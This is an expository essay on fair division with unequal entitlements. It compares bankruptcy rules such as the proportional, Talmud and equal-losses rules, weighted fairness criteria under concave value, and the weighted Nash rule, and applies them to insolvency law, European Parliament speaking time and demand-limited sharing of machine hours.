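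For two people, the contested garment rule gives each person what they would get on average if a coin toss decided whom to pay first. This suggests another way to extend the rule to three heirs, which is to put them in a random order and pay each in full until the money runs out. With €200, Clara gets €100 if she comes first and nothing otherwise, so her average is €33.33. Ben and Anna average €83.33 each. Thomson credits this "random arrival" rule to O'Neill. It differs from the Talmud's rule, although the two agree whenever there are only two claimants.

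### Dividing the money or dividing the shortfall

The heirs could also divide the missing €400 and subtract each person's share of it from their claim. The equal losses rule does this, using the equal awards method to divide the loss. Clara bears €100 and Ben and Anna bear €150 each, which leaves Clara with €0, Ben with €50 and Anna with €150. The two rules are "duals" of each other, and it matters a lot whether the heirs think of themselves as sharing €200 or a loss of €400.

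Under the proportional rule, dividing the amount available gives the same result as dividing the shortfall, as the aunt's second will showed. Paying the fraction E/C of every claim is the same as cancelling the fraction (C − E)/C, because the two fractions add up to 1.

The Talmud and random arrival rules are also self-dual, so self-duality alone doesn't single out the proportional rule. Young showed in 1988 that the proportional rule is the only self-dual rule that also meets a condition about payment in stages, a result that *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency* (2025) restates. Under this condition, if part of the money arrives early, the heirs can divide it, reduce their claims by what they received, and divide the rest later without changing anyone's total.

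The Talmud rule fails this condition. Suppose €200 of the aunt's €300 estate arrives first. The heirs get €50, €75 and €75, which leaves claims of €50, €125 and €225. If they apply the rule to these remaining claims when the last €100 arrives, Clara gets €25 and the others get €37.50 each. The totals are €75, €112.50 and €112.50, whereas a single payment of €300 would give €50, €100 and €150. The heirs could avoid the problem by recalculating from the original claims each time money arrives. Nobody would have to pay anything back, because a larger estate never lowers anybody's share under the Talmud rule. The proportional rule doesn't need this recalculation, which is convenient for a liquidator who sells a firm's assets over several years.

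### Claims larger than the estate

The rules differ most when somebody's claim is far above the amount available. Suppose there is €100 to divide, and Clara claims €100 and Anna €1,000. The proportional rule gives Clara €9.09 and Anna €90.91. The contested garment rule gives them €50 each because neither concedes anything, and equal awards also gives them €50 each. Equal losses gives Anna everything.

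The contested garment rule ignores the part of a claim that exceeds E, so cutting such a claim down to E doesn't change the result. Moulin calls this the truncation property. The equal awards rule also has it, but the proportional and equal losses rules don't. Aumann and Maschler defend the idea by noting that "you cannot get more than there is", so any debt beyond the estate might well be irrelevant. Ignoring the excess also protects small claimants. If Anna's claim were €10,000, the proportional rule would leave Clara with 99 cents, even though Clara's claim and the estate are the same as before.

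But Anna may really have lent €1,000. With €50 each, Clara gets back half of her money and Anna a twentieth of hers. Anna could reasonably ask why €900 of her loan stopped counting when the debtor's money ran out. She could also get around the rule by splitting her claim equally among ten relatives. With eleven claims of €100, her family would get €90.91 in total, the same as under the proportional rule.

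I think truncation is more convincing for disputed ownership than for debts. Nobody can own more than the whole of a garment, so a claim to ten garments is no stronger than a claim to one when only one exists. But someone who lent €1,000 gave up that amount no matter how much the borrower has left. Aumann and Maschler acknowledge that the two people holding the garment can't both be right, while all the debts in a bankruptcy are valid, and that some authorities therefore considered the garment irrelevant to bankruptcy. They see no clear reason why this difference should rule out splitting the contested part equally, but Anna's unpaid €900 seems to me to be one.

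One compromise is to cut any claim larger than E down to E and then divide in proportion. Clara and Anna would get €50 each, as under the contested garment rule, but claims below E would still count in proportion. With three people, this method can conflict with itself. If the claims are €100, €200 and €300 on €200, we cut Anna's claim to €200, and the shares are €40, €80 and €80. Clara and Ben have €120 between them. If they divided that sum by the same method, they would cut Ben's claim to €120 and get €54.55 and €65.45. *The Two-Agent Claims-Truncated Proportional Rule Has No Consistent Extension* proves that no extension of this two-person method to larger groups avoids the conflict. The Talmud rule extends the contested garment rule to larger groups without this conflict.

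### Exaggerated claims

So far all the claims have been true. If nobody checks them, claimants have a reason to exaggerate, because a larger claim never lowers a person's share under any of the four rules and often raises it. Moulin argues that equal awards is the only equitable rule that removes this incentive. His argument works for things that people want only up to a limit, such as server time. A user who needs ten minutes gains nothing by asking for twenty, since the extra minutes are useless to her and asking for them doesn't get her the first ten any sooner. The argument doesn't work for money, because if Clara's claim is below the common award, each euro she adds to it brings her another euro that she wants.

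Courts therefore demand evidence and punish fraud, but evidence costs honest people money too. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) studies what happens when each euro of a true claim costs something to prove and each euro of a false claim costs at least as much. Suppose there is €100, and Anna truthfully claims €100 and Clara €10. Under the proportional rule, Anna would lose only about 8 cents by claiming one euro less. If proving that euro costs her 10 cents in legal fees, she does better by claiming less than she is owed. Clara would gain about 82 cents by claiming one false extra euro, so the penalty must be higher than that to deter her. With more unequal claims, Anna's loss can be as close as we like to zero, and Clara's gain as close as we like to one euro. The proportional rule therefore guarantees honest claims only if honest proof is free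 and each false euro costs at least a euro.

Under the contested garment rule, each euro that either person adds to a claim, up to the size of the estate, brings exactly 50 cents. Each person therefore does best to claim honestly if proving a true euro costs at most 50 cents and proving a false one costs at least 50 cents. Zumer and colleagues prove that no other reasonably smooth rule for two people achieves this over as wide a range of costs. For N people, the widest range comes from a variant of the Talmud rule that switches from equal awards to equal losses at 1/N of the claims instead of at half. Honesty is then best if proving a true euro costs at most 1/N of a euro and proving a false one costs at least 1 − 1/N.

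This is a good argument for the contested garment rule where claims are hard to verify. It matters less for a bank with a signed loan contract, which can prove its claim for almost nothing. Zumer and colleagues also assume that the court caps each claim at the value of the estate. That excludes cases like Anna's €1,000, where the proportional and contested garment rules disagree most.

### When there is more than enough

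In Moulin's example of a surplus, Teresa, a pianist, and David, a violinist, together earn $210,000, which is $60,000 more than their old salaries of $50,000 and $100,000 combined. Moulin compares three ways to divide the total.

| Rule | Teresa | David | Gain over old earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $70,000 | $140,000 | 40% each |
| Equal division of the gain | $80,000 | $130,000 | 60% and 30% |
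| Equal total, with old earnings as a minimum | $105,000 | $105,000 | 110% and 5% |

The proportional split treats the old salaries as measures of what each musician contributes. This makes sense for a famous singer and an unknown accompanist, since most of the audience comes for the singer. The split also makes sense if we regard the salaries they gave up to join the duo as an investment. David invested twice as much as Teresa, and both get a return of 40 per cent.

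Those who favour equal division of the gain reply that neither musician could have earned any of the extra $60,000 without the other, so it's hard to say that David produced two thirds of it. On this view, the old salaries only show what each could earn elsewhere. The third rule goes further and treats the two musicians' contributions as inseparable, like those of two clapping hands. The old salaries then serve only to make sure that nobody loses by joining. If the duo earned $190,000, David would get his old $100,000 and Teresa $90,000.

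The musicians could choose among these rules more fairly before they know how the year will go. Suppose the duo earns only $90,000, which is $60,000 less than their combined old salaries. If they share losses equally as well as gains, Teresa gets $20,000 and David $70,000. The proportional rule gives them $30,000 and $60,000. Teresa does better with equal sharing than with the proportional rule in a good year, and worse in a bad one. If the duo earns only $40,000, sharing losses equally leaves her with nothing after a year's work, which Moulin thinks contradicts even the mildest idea of reward.

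The heirs face the same choice if the aunt leaves €240,000 and her second will covers only €180,000 of it. Dividing the other €60,000 in proportion to the claims would give Anna €30,000, while an equal split would give her €20,000. The choice depends on why the aunt promised the heirs different sums. Proportional division is the natural reading if she meant the sums to reflect how much of her estate each heir should have, but not if she meant Clara's €30,000 to pay off a particular debt.

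### What insolvency law does

Legislators have mostly chosen the proportional rule, but only among creditors of the same rank. Under *The Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016*, the ordinary debts of a company in administration or in a winding up by the court rank equally. If the assets don't cover them, the debts "abate in equal proportions". The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 726* requires payment "pro rata", or in proportion, among claims of the same kind.

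Bankruptcy law ranks creditors before dividing money among them, and the ranking often matters more than the rule used within each rank. The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 507* lists ten kinds of priority claim. Child support and similar family obligations are at the top, although the trustee's costs come before them. The costs of the bankruptcy are next, followed further down by recent wages up to a limit, and then certain taxes. Ordinary unsecured creditors come after all ten, followed by those who filed late without a good excuse, and then by fines and punitive damages. A creditor with a valid security interest, such as a mortgage, isn't on the list because, as the American Bankruptcy Institute explains, that creditor has the first claim on the property itself. English law also pays creditors by class, with some "preferential" debts ahead of ordinary ones.

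Suppose a bankrupt firm has €200, none of it pledged as security, and owes €100 in recent wages, €200 to a supplier and €300 to a bank. A proportional split among all three would pay the workers €33.33. If the wages have priority, the workers get the full €100, and the supplier and the bank split the other €100 in proportion to their claims, getting €40 and €60.

American courts take proportional division seriously. In *Lockwood Corp*, decided by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Nebraska, the firm's reorganisation had become a liquidation, and there was too little money to cover the costs of liquidating it. Professionals who had worked on the reorganisation had to return $488,559 in fees, including $170,000 from the accounting firm KPMG. When about $275,000 was left for claims of their rank, KPMG wanted it to go to those who had returned large sums. The trustee objected that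 the law requires pro rata division among all claims of the same kind. The court said the case law clearly requires this, even if some creditors have to give back interim payments.

Aumann and Maschler describe proportional division as looking "at dollars rather than people". That suits debts that investors can buy and sell, but it suits wages and child support less well, because there it matters who goes unpaid. The law gives such claims priority instead of changing the formula. Ju and colleagues characterise rules that combine proportional division with a fixed order of priority, such as repaying bonds before stocks.

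If the assets exceed the debts, American law first pays the creditors interest at the legal rate from the date of the bankruptcy filing, in amounts roughly proportional to their claims. The debtor gets the rest, so the creditors don't divide the whole surplus the way Teresa and David might.

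## When each extra unit is worth less than the last

When value is linear, weighted proportionality and weighted envy-freeness both lead to the proportional split. But extra money usually becomes less useful as the amount grows. Anna might use her first €10,000 to pay off an overdraft at 15 per cent and her second to pay off a car loan at 6 per cent, and put everything after that into savings at 2 per cent. The first €10,000 is then worth €1,500 a year to her, the second €600 and each later one €200. A progressive income tax has a similar effect, because people keep less of each extra euro as their income rises.

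Extra units of other goods are also worth less than the first ones. *Computing welfare and fairness in allocating identical goods with entitlements* (Zaker, 2026) gives the example of seats in a legislature. A party's first seat gives it a voice, while its 101st hardly changes its influence. Each extra processor speeds up a computing job by less than the one before, because some steps can't run at the same time. The first vaccine doses in a region go to the people at the highest risk, so later doses go to people who need them less.

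Suppose, for illustration, that v(x) = √x for all three heirs, with x in tens of thousands of euros. The whole €120,000 would then be worth √12, or about 3.46, to each heir.

### Everybody's guarantee is easy to meet

The proportional split still satisfies weighted proportionality. The proof takes one line. In the definition of a concave function, let the two amounts be E and zero, and let λ be the person's weight w. Then

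v(wE) ≥ w v(E) + (1 − w) v(0) = w v(E)

because v(0) = 0. Clara, for example, is entitled to a sixth, and a sixth of 3.46 is 0.58. Her €20,000 is worth 1.41 to her, which is 41 per cent of the value of the whole. Ben gets 58 per cent of the value of the whole by his own estimate, and Anna gets 71 per cent.

The proof works for any concave function, and the function can differ from heir to heir. An executor who pays out in proportion can therefore be sure of meeting everybody's guarantee, even if they know only that extra money is never worth more to an heir than the money before it. No other split offers this certainty, because any other split pays somebody less than their proportional share, and the guarantee fails if that person's value is linear (which counts as concave).

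If the executor does know the value functions, many other splits pass. With the square root, the requirement √x_i ≥ w_i √E means x_i ≥ w_i² E:

- Anna needs at least 1/4 of the money, or €30,000.
- Ben needs at least 1/9, or €13,333.
- Clara needs at least 1/36, or €3,333.

These minimums use up €46,667, and weighted proportionality doesn't assign the remaining €73,333 to anyone. Equal shares of €40,000 meet the minimums, and so does a split that gives Clara €76,667 and leaves Anna, who is entitled to half, with a quarter of the money. Pareto efficiency doesn't help choose among these splits. Any split that pays out the whole sum is efficient, because nobody can gain a euro unless somebody else loses one.

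### Why the largest heir now has the complaint

Weighted envy-freeness narrows the choice much further and rules out the proportional split. Anna's €60,000 is worth 2.45 to her, which is 4.90 per unit of weight. She would value Clara's €20,000 at 1.41, which is 8.49 per unit of Clara's weight. So Anna has weighted envy towards Clara, even though she has three times as much money.

Since all three heirs have the same value function, each pair's two inequalities can both hold only if the two heirs get the same value per unit of weight. So √x_i must be proportional to w_i, and x_i to w_i². The squared weights are in the ratio 9 to 4 to 1, which gives Anna €77,143, Ben €34,286 and Clara €8,571. These shares are worth 2.78, 1.85 and 0.93, in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1. Weighted equitability requires the same ratio of values, so it selects the same split.

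The faster each extra euro loses value, the more both criteria favour Anna. With cube roots instead of square roots, she gets €90,000, Ben €26,667 and Clara €3,333. Anna is supposed to get three times as much value as Clara, and because extra money adds so little value, that takes 27 times as much money. Dividing in proportion to squared weights also rewards Ben and Clara for pooling their entitlements.

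If the value functions differ, weighted envy-freeness can become impossible. Suppose Anna's value is the square root of the amount she gets and Ben's is linear. To avoid weighted envy, Anna must get at least €2.25 for every euro Ben gets, but Ben will envy her if she gets more than €1.50 for every euro he gets. Both conditions hold only if Anna and Ben get nothing, and if Clara then got the money, they would both envy her. *Weighted Envy-Freeness in Indivisible Item Allocation* (2019) notes that a weighted envy-free division always exists for perfectly divisible goods such as land or time at a facility. That result comes from cake-cutting, where the values of separate pieces add up, and it doesn't carry over to concave value.

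Weighted equitability doesn't have this problem. Zaker looks for the split that maximizes the lowest value per unit of weight, and proves that for a divisible good and continuous value functions, this split gives everybody the same value per unit of weight. Zaker calls this minimum "Rawlsian" welfare, after the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. The name is misleading when entitlements are unequal. Under the proportional split, Anna has the lowest value per unit of weight, even though she has the most money and satisfaction.

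### Adding up the values

Another approach is to maximise the heirs' total value, ignoring the weights. To do this, they should keep moving money to whoever gets the most from the next euro. As all three have the same square root function, that is always the person with the least money, so they end up with €40,000 each. The total value is then 6.00, compared with 5.86 for the proportional split and 5.55 for the equitable one. The split is also equal for any other function that the heirs share and that keeps flattening. Because this rule ignores the weights, it can't respect entitlements.

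They can put the weights back by maximising the weighted sum, ½√x_A + ⅓√x_B + ⅙√x_C. This sum is largest when an extra euro would add the same amount whoever got it. That amount is w_i/(2√x_i), so √x_i is again proportional to w_i, and the shares are again €77,143, €34,286 and €8,571.

This matches the equitable split only by coincidence. If v(x) = x^a for some exponent a between 0 and 1, equitability makes the shares proportional to w_i^(1/a), and the weighted sum makes them proportional to w_i^(1/(1−a)). These exponents are equal only when a = 1/2. With cube-root value, the weighted sum gives about €69,100, €37,600 and €13,300, compared with the equitable €90,000, €26,667 and €3,333. With linear value, the weighted sum gives Anna the whole €120,000, because each euro counts for ½ if she gets it and for less if anyone else does.

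Zaker also shows how to find such splits when the good comes in identical whole units. For the weighted sum, the method hands out one unit at a time, always to the person for whom it adds the most. Suppose the heirs are dividing twelve bonds of €10,000 each. The first bond adds 0.50 if Anna gets it, 0.33 if Ben does and 0.17 if Clara does, so Anna gets it. A second bond for Anna would add only 0.21, so the next one goes to Ben. After twelve steps Anna has eight bonds, Ben three and Clara one. The method works because, when value is concave, each extra unit a person receives adds no more than the one before, so no earlier choice needs to be reversed.

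The heirs can maximise the lowest value per unit of weight by giving each bond to whoever has the lowest value per unit of weight so far. Anna then gets seven bonds, Ben four and Clara one. The results of the two methods differ by one bond, but they would be the same if the money were perfectly divisible.

### The weighted Nash rule

The weighted Nash rule multiplies values instead of adding them. *Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited* (2021) defines it as choosing the division that maximises the product of everybody's values, each raised to the power of its owner's weight. For the heirs, that product is

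v_A(x_A)^(1/2) × v_B(x_B)^(1/3) × v_C(x_C)^(1/6)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so this amounts to maximising the weighted sum of ln v_i(x_i). At the best split, w_i v_i′(x_i)/v_i(x_i) is the same for everybody, where v_i′ is the value of one more euro and v_i′/v_i is the relative gain from it. If v(x) = √x, then v′/v equals 1/(2x), so w_i/x_i must be the same for everybody, which gives the proportional split of €60,000, €40,000 and €20,000. Cube roots, or any other exponent that all three share, give the same split.

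The split this rule chooses doesn't depend on the units each person uses. If Ben multiplies all his values by ten, he multiplies every possible product by the same number, so the best split stays the best. Under the earlier rules based on sums and on equal values, the same change can alter the split.

*Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations* (2023) places the weighted Nash rule in a larger family of rules, each of which maximises the weighted sum of some increasing function f of people's values. The plain weighted sum uses f(v) = v, and the weighted Nash rule uses f(v) = ln v. When value is linear, the best split makes w_i f′(x_i) equal for everybody. The proportional split, x_i = w_i E, meets this condition for all weights only if f′(x) is proportional to 1/x, which is true only of the logarithm and its multiples. Weighted Nash is therefore the only rule in the family that always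 agrees with the proportional rule when value is linear.

The rule comes from the theory of bargaining. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked which agreement two people should reach when both know what they will get if the talks fail. He stated several axioms, including symmetry, which gives equal results to people in equal positions, and proved that only the agreement with the largest product of gains satisfies them all. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, dropped symmetry and kept the other axioms. The remaining solutions maximize weighted products of gains, and Kalai showed that they are exactly the ones produced by copying the players and applying Nash's original solution to the copies. This is close to the copies argument for the proportional rule. With three Annas, two Bens and one Clara, Anna's value appears three times in the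 product, Ben's twice and Clara's once. The sixth root of that product is the weighted Nash product.

Kalai's theorem is about what two bargainers would agree on, so the weights can represent bargaining strength as easily as moral or legal entitlement. The theorem supports calling the weighted Nash rule fair only if one already thinks the axioms are fair.

The rule does keep everybody's guarantee when value is concave. Take the weighted Nash split and move a small fraction ε of the way towards giving Anna everything. Concavity ensures that Ben and Clara each lose at most the fraction ε of their value, and that Anna gains at least ε times the difference between v_A(E) and v_A(x_A). For small ε, the logarithm of the product therefore changes by at least

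ε [w_A (v_A(E)/v_A(x_A) − 1) − (1 − w_A)]

This can't be positive, because the product was already as large as possible. Rearranging gives v_A(x_A) ≥ w_A v_A(E), and the same argument works for Ben and Clara.

But if people's value functions have different shapes, the rule no longer gives proportional shares. Suppose v_i(x) = x^(a_i), where each heir has their own exponent a_i. The relative gain from one more euro is a_i/x_i, so the shares are in proportion to w_i a_i. If Anna's exponent is 1/2 and Ben's and Clara's are 1, the products w_i a_i are 1/4, 1/3 and 1/6. Anna gets €40,000, Ben €53,333 and Clara €26,667. Anna's share is above her guaranteed minimum of €30,000 but a third less than her proportional share, because 1 per cent more money gives her only about half a per cent more value, while it gives the others a full 1 per cent.

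Anna would not lose this if a market divided the money. Babaioff and colleagues describe treating each person's entitlement as a budget and looking for prices at which people buy exactly what there is. *Best of Both Worlds* (2022) proves that when the values of items add up and items can be split, the weighted Nash division is such a market outcome. With one homogeneous good there is only one price, so Anna's budget of 1/2 buys half of the good whatever the shape of her value function, as long as she always wants more. The market therefore gives the proportional split for all such value functions, while weighted Nash gives it only when the heirs' functions have suitable shapes.

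The rule can also go wrong when units can't be split. Suppose three users share three one-hour slots on a server, with weights of 90, 5 and 5 per cent. If anybody gets no slot, the product is zero, so each user gets one, although the first is entitled to 2.7. *Weighted Fairness Notions for Indivisible Items Revisited* proves that with identical items the rule can fail even versions of weighted proportionality that allow a shortfall of about one item. Babaioff and colleagues give a similar example, in which the last person receives an unattractive item however large her entitlement is. *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations* mentions an alternative from the same family, based on the harmonic numbers, with stronger guarantees against weighted envy. Under this alternative, a user's first slot counts for 1, the second for 1/2 and the third for 1/3, and all three slots in the server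 example go to the user with 90 per cent.

### What exactly a weight multiplies

The rules produce four different results from the same will and the same value function:

| With v(x) = √x for all three heirs | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for weighted proportionality | €30,000 | €13,333 | €3,333 |
| Proportional rule and weighted Nash rule | €60,000 | €40,000 | €20,000 |
| Weighted envy-freeness, weighted equitability and largest weighted sum | €77,143 | €34,286 | €8,571 |
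| Largest unweighted sum | €40,000 | €40,000 | €40,000 |

Much of the disagreement is about what the weights mean. If the aunt had written that Anna should get three times as much money as Clara, the weight would apply to the amount, and Anna would get €60,000 and Clara €20,000. If she had written that Anna should benefit three times as much from the inheritance, the weight would apply to the value of the money to each of them, and the answer would be the equitable split. If she had written that Anna's interests should count three times as much as Clara's, the weight would apply to each person's importance, which leads to the weighted sum.

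With linear value, using the weights to scale amounts gives the same split as using them to scale value (measured on a common scale), because three times the money is three times the value. Scaling importance instead gives Anna everything. The weighted sum matches the proportional split only if value is logarithmic, so that 1 per cent more money is worth the same at every level. Weighted Nash produces the proportional split by taking the logarithm of value itself. Wills and contracts nearly always specify fractions of the money, so most people who write them never have to choose among these meanings of the weights. The choice matters when the weights come from merit, need or effort, and nobody has said what they apply to.

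### Are people entitled to money or to what it does for them?

One objection to using value functions at all is that people can be entitled to an amount, however much they value it. If a company pays a dividend of €1 a share, a shareholder with 500 shares gets €500 whether she will spend it on rent or on wine, and she has no case for a larger dividend if she enjoys money less than other shareholders do. By the same reasoning, the aunt left Anna half of the estate, not half of the happiness the family would get from it.

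This objection doesn't defeat weighted proportionality, because the proportional split satisfies that criterion for every concave value function. It does count against the rules that would move money away from that split. Suppose Ben has acquired such expensive tastes that any amount of money is worth half as much to him as to his cousins, so that his value is ½√x.

| Rule | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
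| Weighted equitability | €41,538 | €73,846 | €4,615 |
| Largest weighted sum | €98,182 | €10,909 | €10,909 |
| Weighted Nash and proportional rules | €60,000 | €40,000 | €20,000 |

Few people would accept what equitability or the weighted sum does to Ben's share. Equitability more than doubles it, from €34,286 to €73,846, to make up for his tastes. The weighted sum cuts it from €34,286 to less than a third of that, below his guarantee of €13,333, because he benefits less from money.

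In a 1981 essay on equality of welfare, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against the first kind of change. He imagined a man, Louis, who has the same resources as everyone else and deliberately cultivates a taste for luxuries. Louis then needs more money to be as satisfied as the others. If justice required equal welfare, the others would have to give up some of their resources to pay for the tastes he chose. Dworkin concluded that justice should equalise people's resources and leave them responsible for how they use them.

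People who favour compensation reply that some people get less from money for reasons they didn't choose. If Ben needs a wheelchair and a carer, €40,000 does much less for him than for Anna, and it seems callous to treat this like a taste for champagne. Dworkin agreed about disabilities, and proposed compensating people as if everyone had been able to buy insurance against disability on equal terms. This gives disabled people extra resources without requiring equal welfare.

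G. A. Cohen took the argument further in 1989. In one of his examples, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul didn't choose to find fishing dull. Cohen thought Paul has a claim to help if he couldn't have avoided his expensive taste, because what matters is whether the disadvantage came from choice or luck. Dworkin answered that people don't usually regard their convictions about what is worth doing as bad luck. Paul would not take a pill to make him prefer fishing. A craving he wished he didn't have would be more like an illness.

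Cohen's argument is strong when the question is how much people should have in the first place. It is weaker once the entitlements are settled, because the aunt may already have allowed for Ben's disability when she set his weight. It matters more when the entitlement depends on what the money does for people. If the aunt had left a fund "for the support" of the three, a trustee who ignored Ben's care costs and paid everyone in proportion to fixed weights would have misread the bequest.

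Value functions also call for caution because only their owners know them. Under equitability, Ben gains by saying that money does little for him, and under the weighted sum he gains by saying that it does a lot. Zaker assumes that people report truthfully, and suggests encouraging this by not telling them which of the two quantities the divider will maximise. That might work once, but heirs with a lawyer would probably find out. Under weighted Nash, Ben gains nothing by doubling or halving all his reported values, but he can still gain by pretending that his value is closer to linear than it is. The proportional rule doesn't require this information.

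### Dividing part equally and part in proportion

A group can allow for falling value without measuring it by dividing part of the good equally and the rest in proportion. If α is the fraction to divide equally among n people, then

x_i = αE/n + (1 − α) w_i E

Suppose the heirs divide a third of their 120 minutes on the server equally and the rest in proportion to their weights. Each heir gets 13.3 minutes from the equal part. The other 80 minutes give Anna 40, Ben 26.7 and Clara 13.3. Their totals are 53.3, 40 and 26.7 minutes, instead of the 60, 40 and 20 they would get under the proportional rule. Ben's total doesn't change because his weight of 1/3 is the same as an equal share.

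Weighted proportionality limits α. With linear value, any equal part takes Anna below her guarantee of 60 minutes. If the value of x minutes is √x, she needs only 30 minutes, and the heirs could divide everything equally. If it is x^0.8, which is only slightly concave, she needs 120 × (1/2)^1.25, or about 50.5 minutes, so they can divide up to about 48 per cent equally. The case for an equal part therefore depends on how quickly the value of each extra minute falls.

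Legislatures use this kind of rule for speaking time. Under the Rules of Procedure of the European Parliament (2023), political groups shared a first fraction of the time for a debate equally and a second fraction in proportion to their membership. The Rules set no size for either fraction. The European Parliament's *Amendments to Parliament’s Rules of Procedure implementing the parliamentary reform ‘Parliament 2024’* (2024), which took effect on 16 July 2024, added a sentence requiring groups' speaking time to be in proportion to their size, but kept the two fractions. Members outside any group now get time based only on the proportional fraction. The provision is now Rule 178 (European Parliament, 2025).

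In the published timetables, small groups still get more than a proportional share. The European Parliament's *Agenda* (2025) for 10 July lists debates with 29 and 90 minutes for members, and its *Agenda* (2026) for 11 March lists blocks of 90 and 240 minutes. The largest group is the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), and the smallest is the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN).

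| Time for members | EPP | ESN | EPP ÷ ESN | The same after taking 2 minutes off each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes | 5½ | 2½ | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| 90 minutes | 21½ | 5 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| 240 minutes | 61 | 11 | 5.5 | 6.6 |

The last column is nearly constant, so the figures fit a rule that gives every group about two minutes and divides the rest by size. The equal part is more than half of the 29-minute debate and about 7 per cent of the 240-minute block. An equal part makes sense if the first two minutes are the most valuable, because a group needs about that long to state its position however long the debate is. The Parliament tried out new debating procedures in June 2026, such as fixed start and end times, but Agence Europe's *MEPS are trialling new procedural rules during June’s plenary session* lists no new formula among them.

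The Parliament used a different mixture in 2024 when it questioned the nominees for European Commissioner. According to the European Parliament's *Distribution of Speaking Time* (2024), each group had five minutes in the first round and three in the last, counting the nominee's answers. At hearings with one or two invited committees, the EPP had 24 minutes in the longer middle round and ESN had three. Over the whole hearing, the EPP had 32 minutes and ESN had 11, a ratio of about 3 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 in the middle round.

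Governing coalitions are known for dividing cabinet posts among their parties in proportion to size. Smith and Goplerud argue in *Coalitions and the Allocation of Speaking Time in Legislatures* that coalition parties also share speaking time roughly by size, with a bias towards small parties. Speaking time is easier to adjust than cabinet posts because it can change from one debate to the next.

One can also defend the mixture without appealing to value, by arguing that its two parts serve separate entitlements. On this view, groups have an equal right to be heard as groups, and their members have a right to be heard as members, which favours large groups. The Parliament's Rules also require the allocation of time to consider that members with disabilities might need more of it. This applies the compensation view to minutes, and hardly anybody would call the need for extra time an expensive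 taste.

Neither defence determines how large the equal part should be, so large and small groups have to bargain over it. The equal part also rewards splitting up. If the EPP split into two groups in the 90-minute debate, together they would gain two minutes from the equal part and lose about half a minute from the proportional part, a net gain of about a minute and a half. The Parliament limits this by setting requirements for forming a group. According to its guide to plenary sessions, *La plénière* (2024), a group needs at least 23 members, elected in at least a quarter of the member states.

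## When a share is useless above or below a certain size

People still want an extra hour even when it is worth less to them than the one before. But some people reach a point where another hour is worth nothing because they have no work left to do. Others get nothing from their share until it is big enough. For example, a 90-minute share is useless to someone whose computing job takes 100 minutes.

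### People who can use only so much

Suppose the aunt also left Anna, Ben and Clara a milling machine that can run for 60 hours a week. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the proportional rule gives them 30, 20 and 10 hours. But Anna has only 20 hours of work for the machine, while Ben and Clara have 30 hours each. The machine would stand idle for 10 hours a week while Ben and Clara turned work away.

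Call the amount that person i can use the demand, d_i. The heirs can avoid the waste with the rule

x_i = min(d_i, λ w_i)

where λ is the number that makes the shares add up to 60. This is the constrained equal awards rule with weights added and with demands in place of claims. Anna's proportional share is more than she can use, so she gets her 20 hours. The other 40 go to Ben and Clara in the ratio 2 to 1, which gives them 26.7 and 13.3. Both amounts are below 30, so the calculation stops there, with λ = 80.

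Nobody is worse off than under the proportional split. λ is at least 60, since otherwise the shares would add up to less than 60, so everybody gets either all they can use or at least their proportional share.

Anna gives up ten hours and gets nothing for them, which seems reasonable if the hours are useless to her. But if she could rent them to a neighbour for €50 an hour, she would have a use for them, and her demand would be all 30 hours. She can rent them out if the aunt left her half of the machine's time, but perhaps not if the aunt left her only a right to use the machine for her own work.

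### Why it pays to state the true demand

Only the owners know their demands, so it matters whether they have a reason to lie. Suppose they divided the hours in proportion to the demands they state. The true demands add up to 80, so each owner would get three quarters of what they asked for, or 15, 22.5 and 22.5 hours. If Clara then asks for 50 hours instead of 30, the total is 100 and everybody gets 60 per cent. Clara gets the 30 hours she wanted, Anna gets 12 and Ben gets 18. Anna and Ben would soon learn to do the same. Once everybody asks for all 60 hours, each gets 20 and we can't learn their true demands from what they state. Multiplying each stated demand by its owner's weight doesn't help, because a larger stated demand still brings a larger share.

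Under the rule min(d_i, λ w_i), as under equal awards, people who want only a limited amount gain nothing by exaggerating. Ben wants 30 and gets 26.7. If he claimed 50, he would still get 26.7, because 30 and 50 are both above that amount. If he claimed less than 26.7, he would get only what he claimed. The same reasoning applies to Clara.

Sprumont (1991), in *The Division Problem with Single-Peaked Preferences*, considered people with equal rights who each have an ideal amount, d_i, and like other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. He proved that only one rule is efficient, ignores people's names and never lets anyone gain by misreporting their ideal amount. It gives each person min(d_i, λ), with the same λ for everybody. The result still holds if the rule must be envy-free instead of ignoring names.

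Sprumont's rule also covers the opposite problem, in which people together want less than the total they must take. Each person then gets max(d_i, μ), where μ is again set so that the shares add up to the total. Suppose the three heirs have to staff a shop for 60 hours a week, share the duty in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, and would like to work 10, 25 and 5 hours. With weights w_i of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, each works max(d_i, μ w_i) hours. Here μ is 52.5, so Anna works 26.25 hours, Ben 25 and Clara 8.75. Anna would still work 26.25 hours if she said she wanted to work none.

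His assumption does matter for the machine. Anna loses nothing by asking for 30 hours and leaving ten unused, unless she would rather not have the extra hours. A small charge for unused reserved hours would give her a reason to ask for only 20.

When entitlements are unequal, a rule must take into account who each person is, and many other rules then make honesty the best policy. One serves people in a fixed order. If Anna comes first, then Ben and then Clara, they get 20, 30 and 10 hours, and nobody gains by lying. *Strategy-Proof Allotment Rules*, a 1997 paper by Barberà, Jackson and Alejandro Neme, considers people who start with different claims or priorities. It describes all the rules that are efficient, make honesty the best policy and meet one further condition. If someone changes her stated demand and her own share changes as a result, everybody else's shares must move in the opposite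 direction or stay put. Both the weighted rule and the fixed order meet these conditions.

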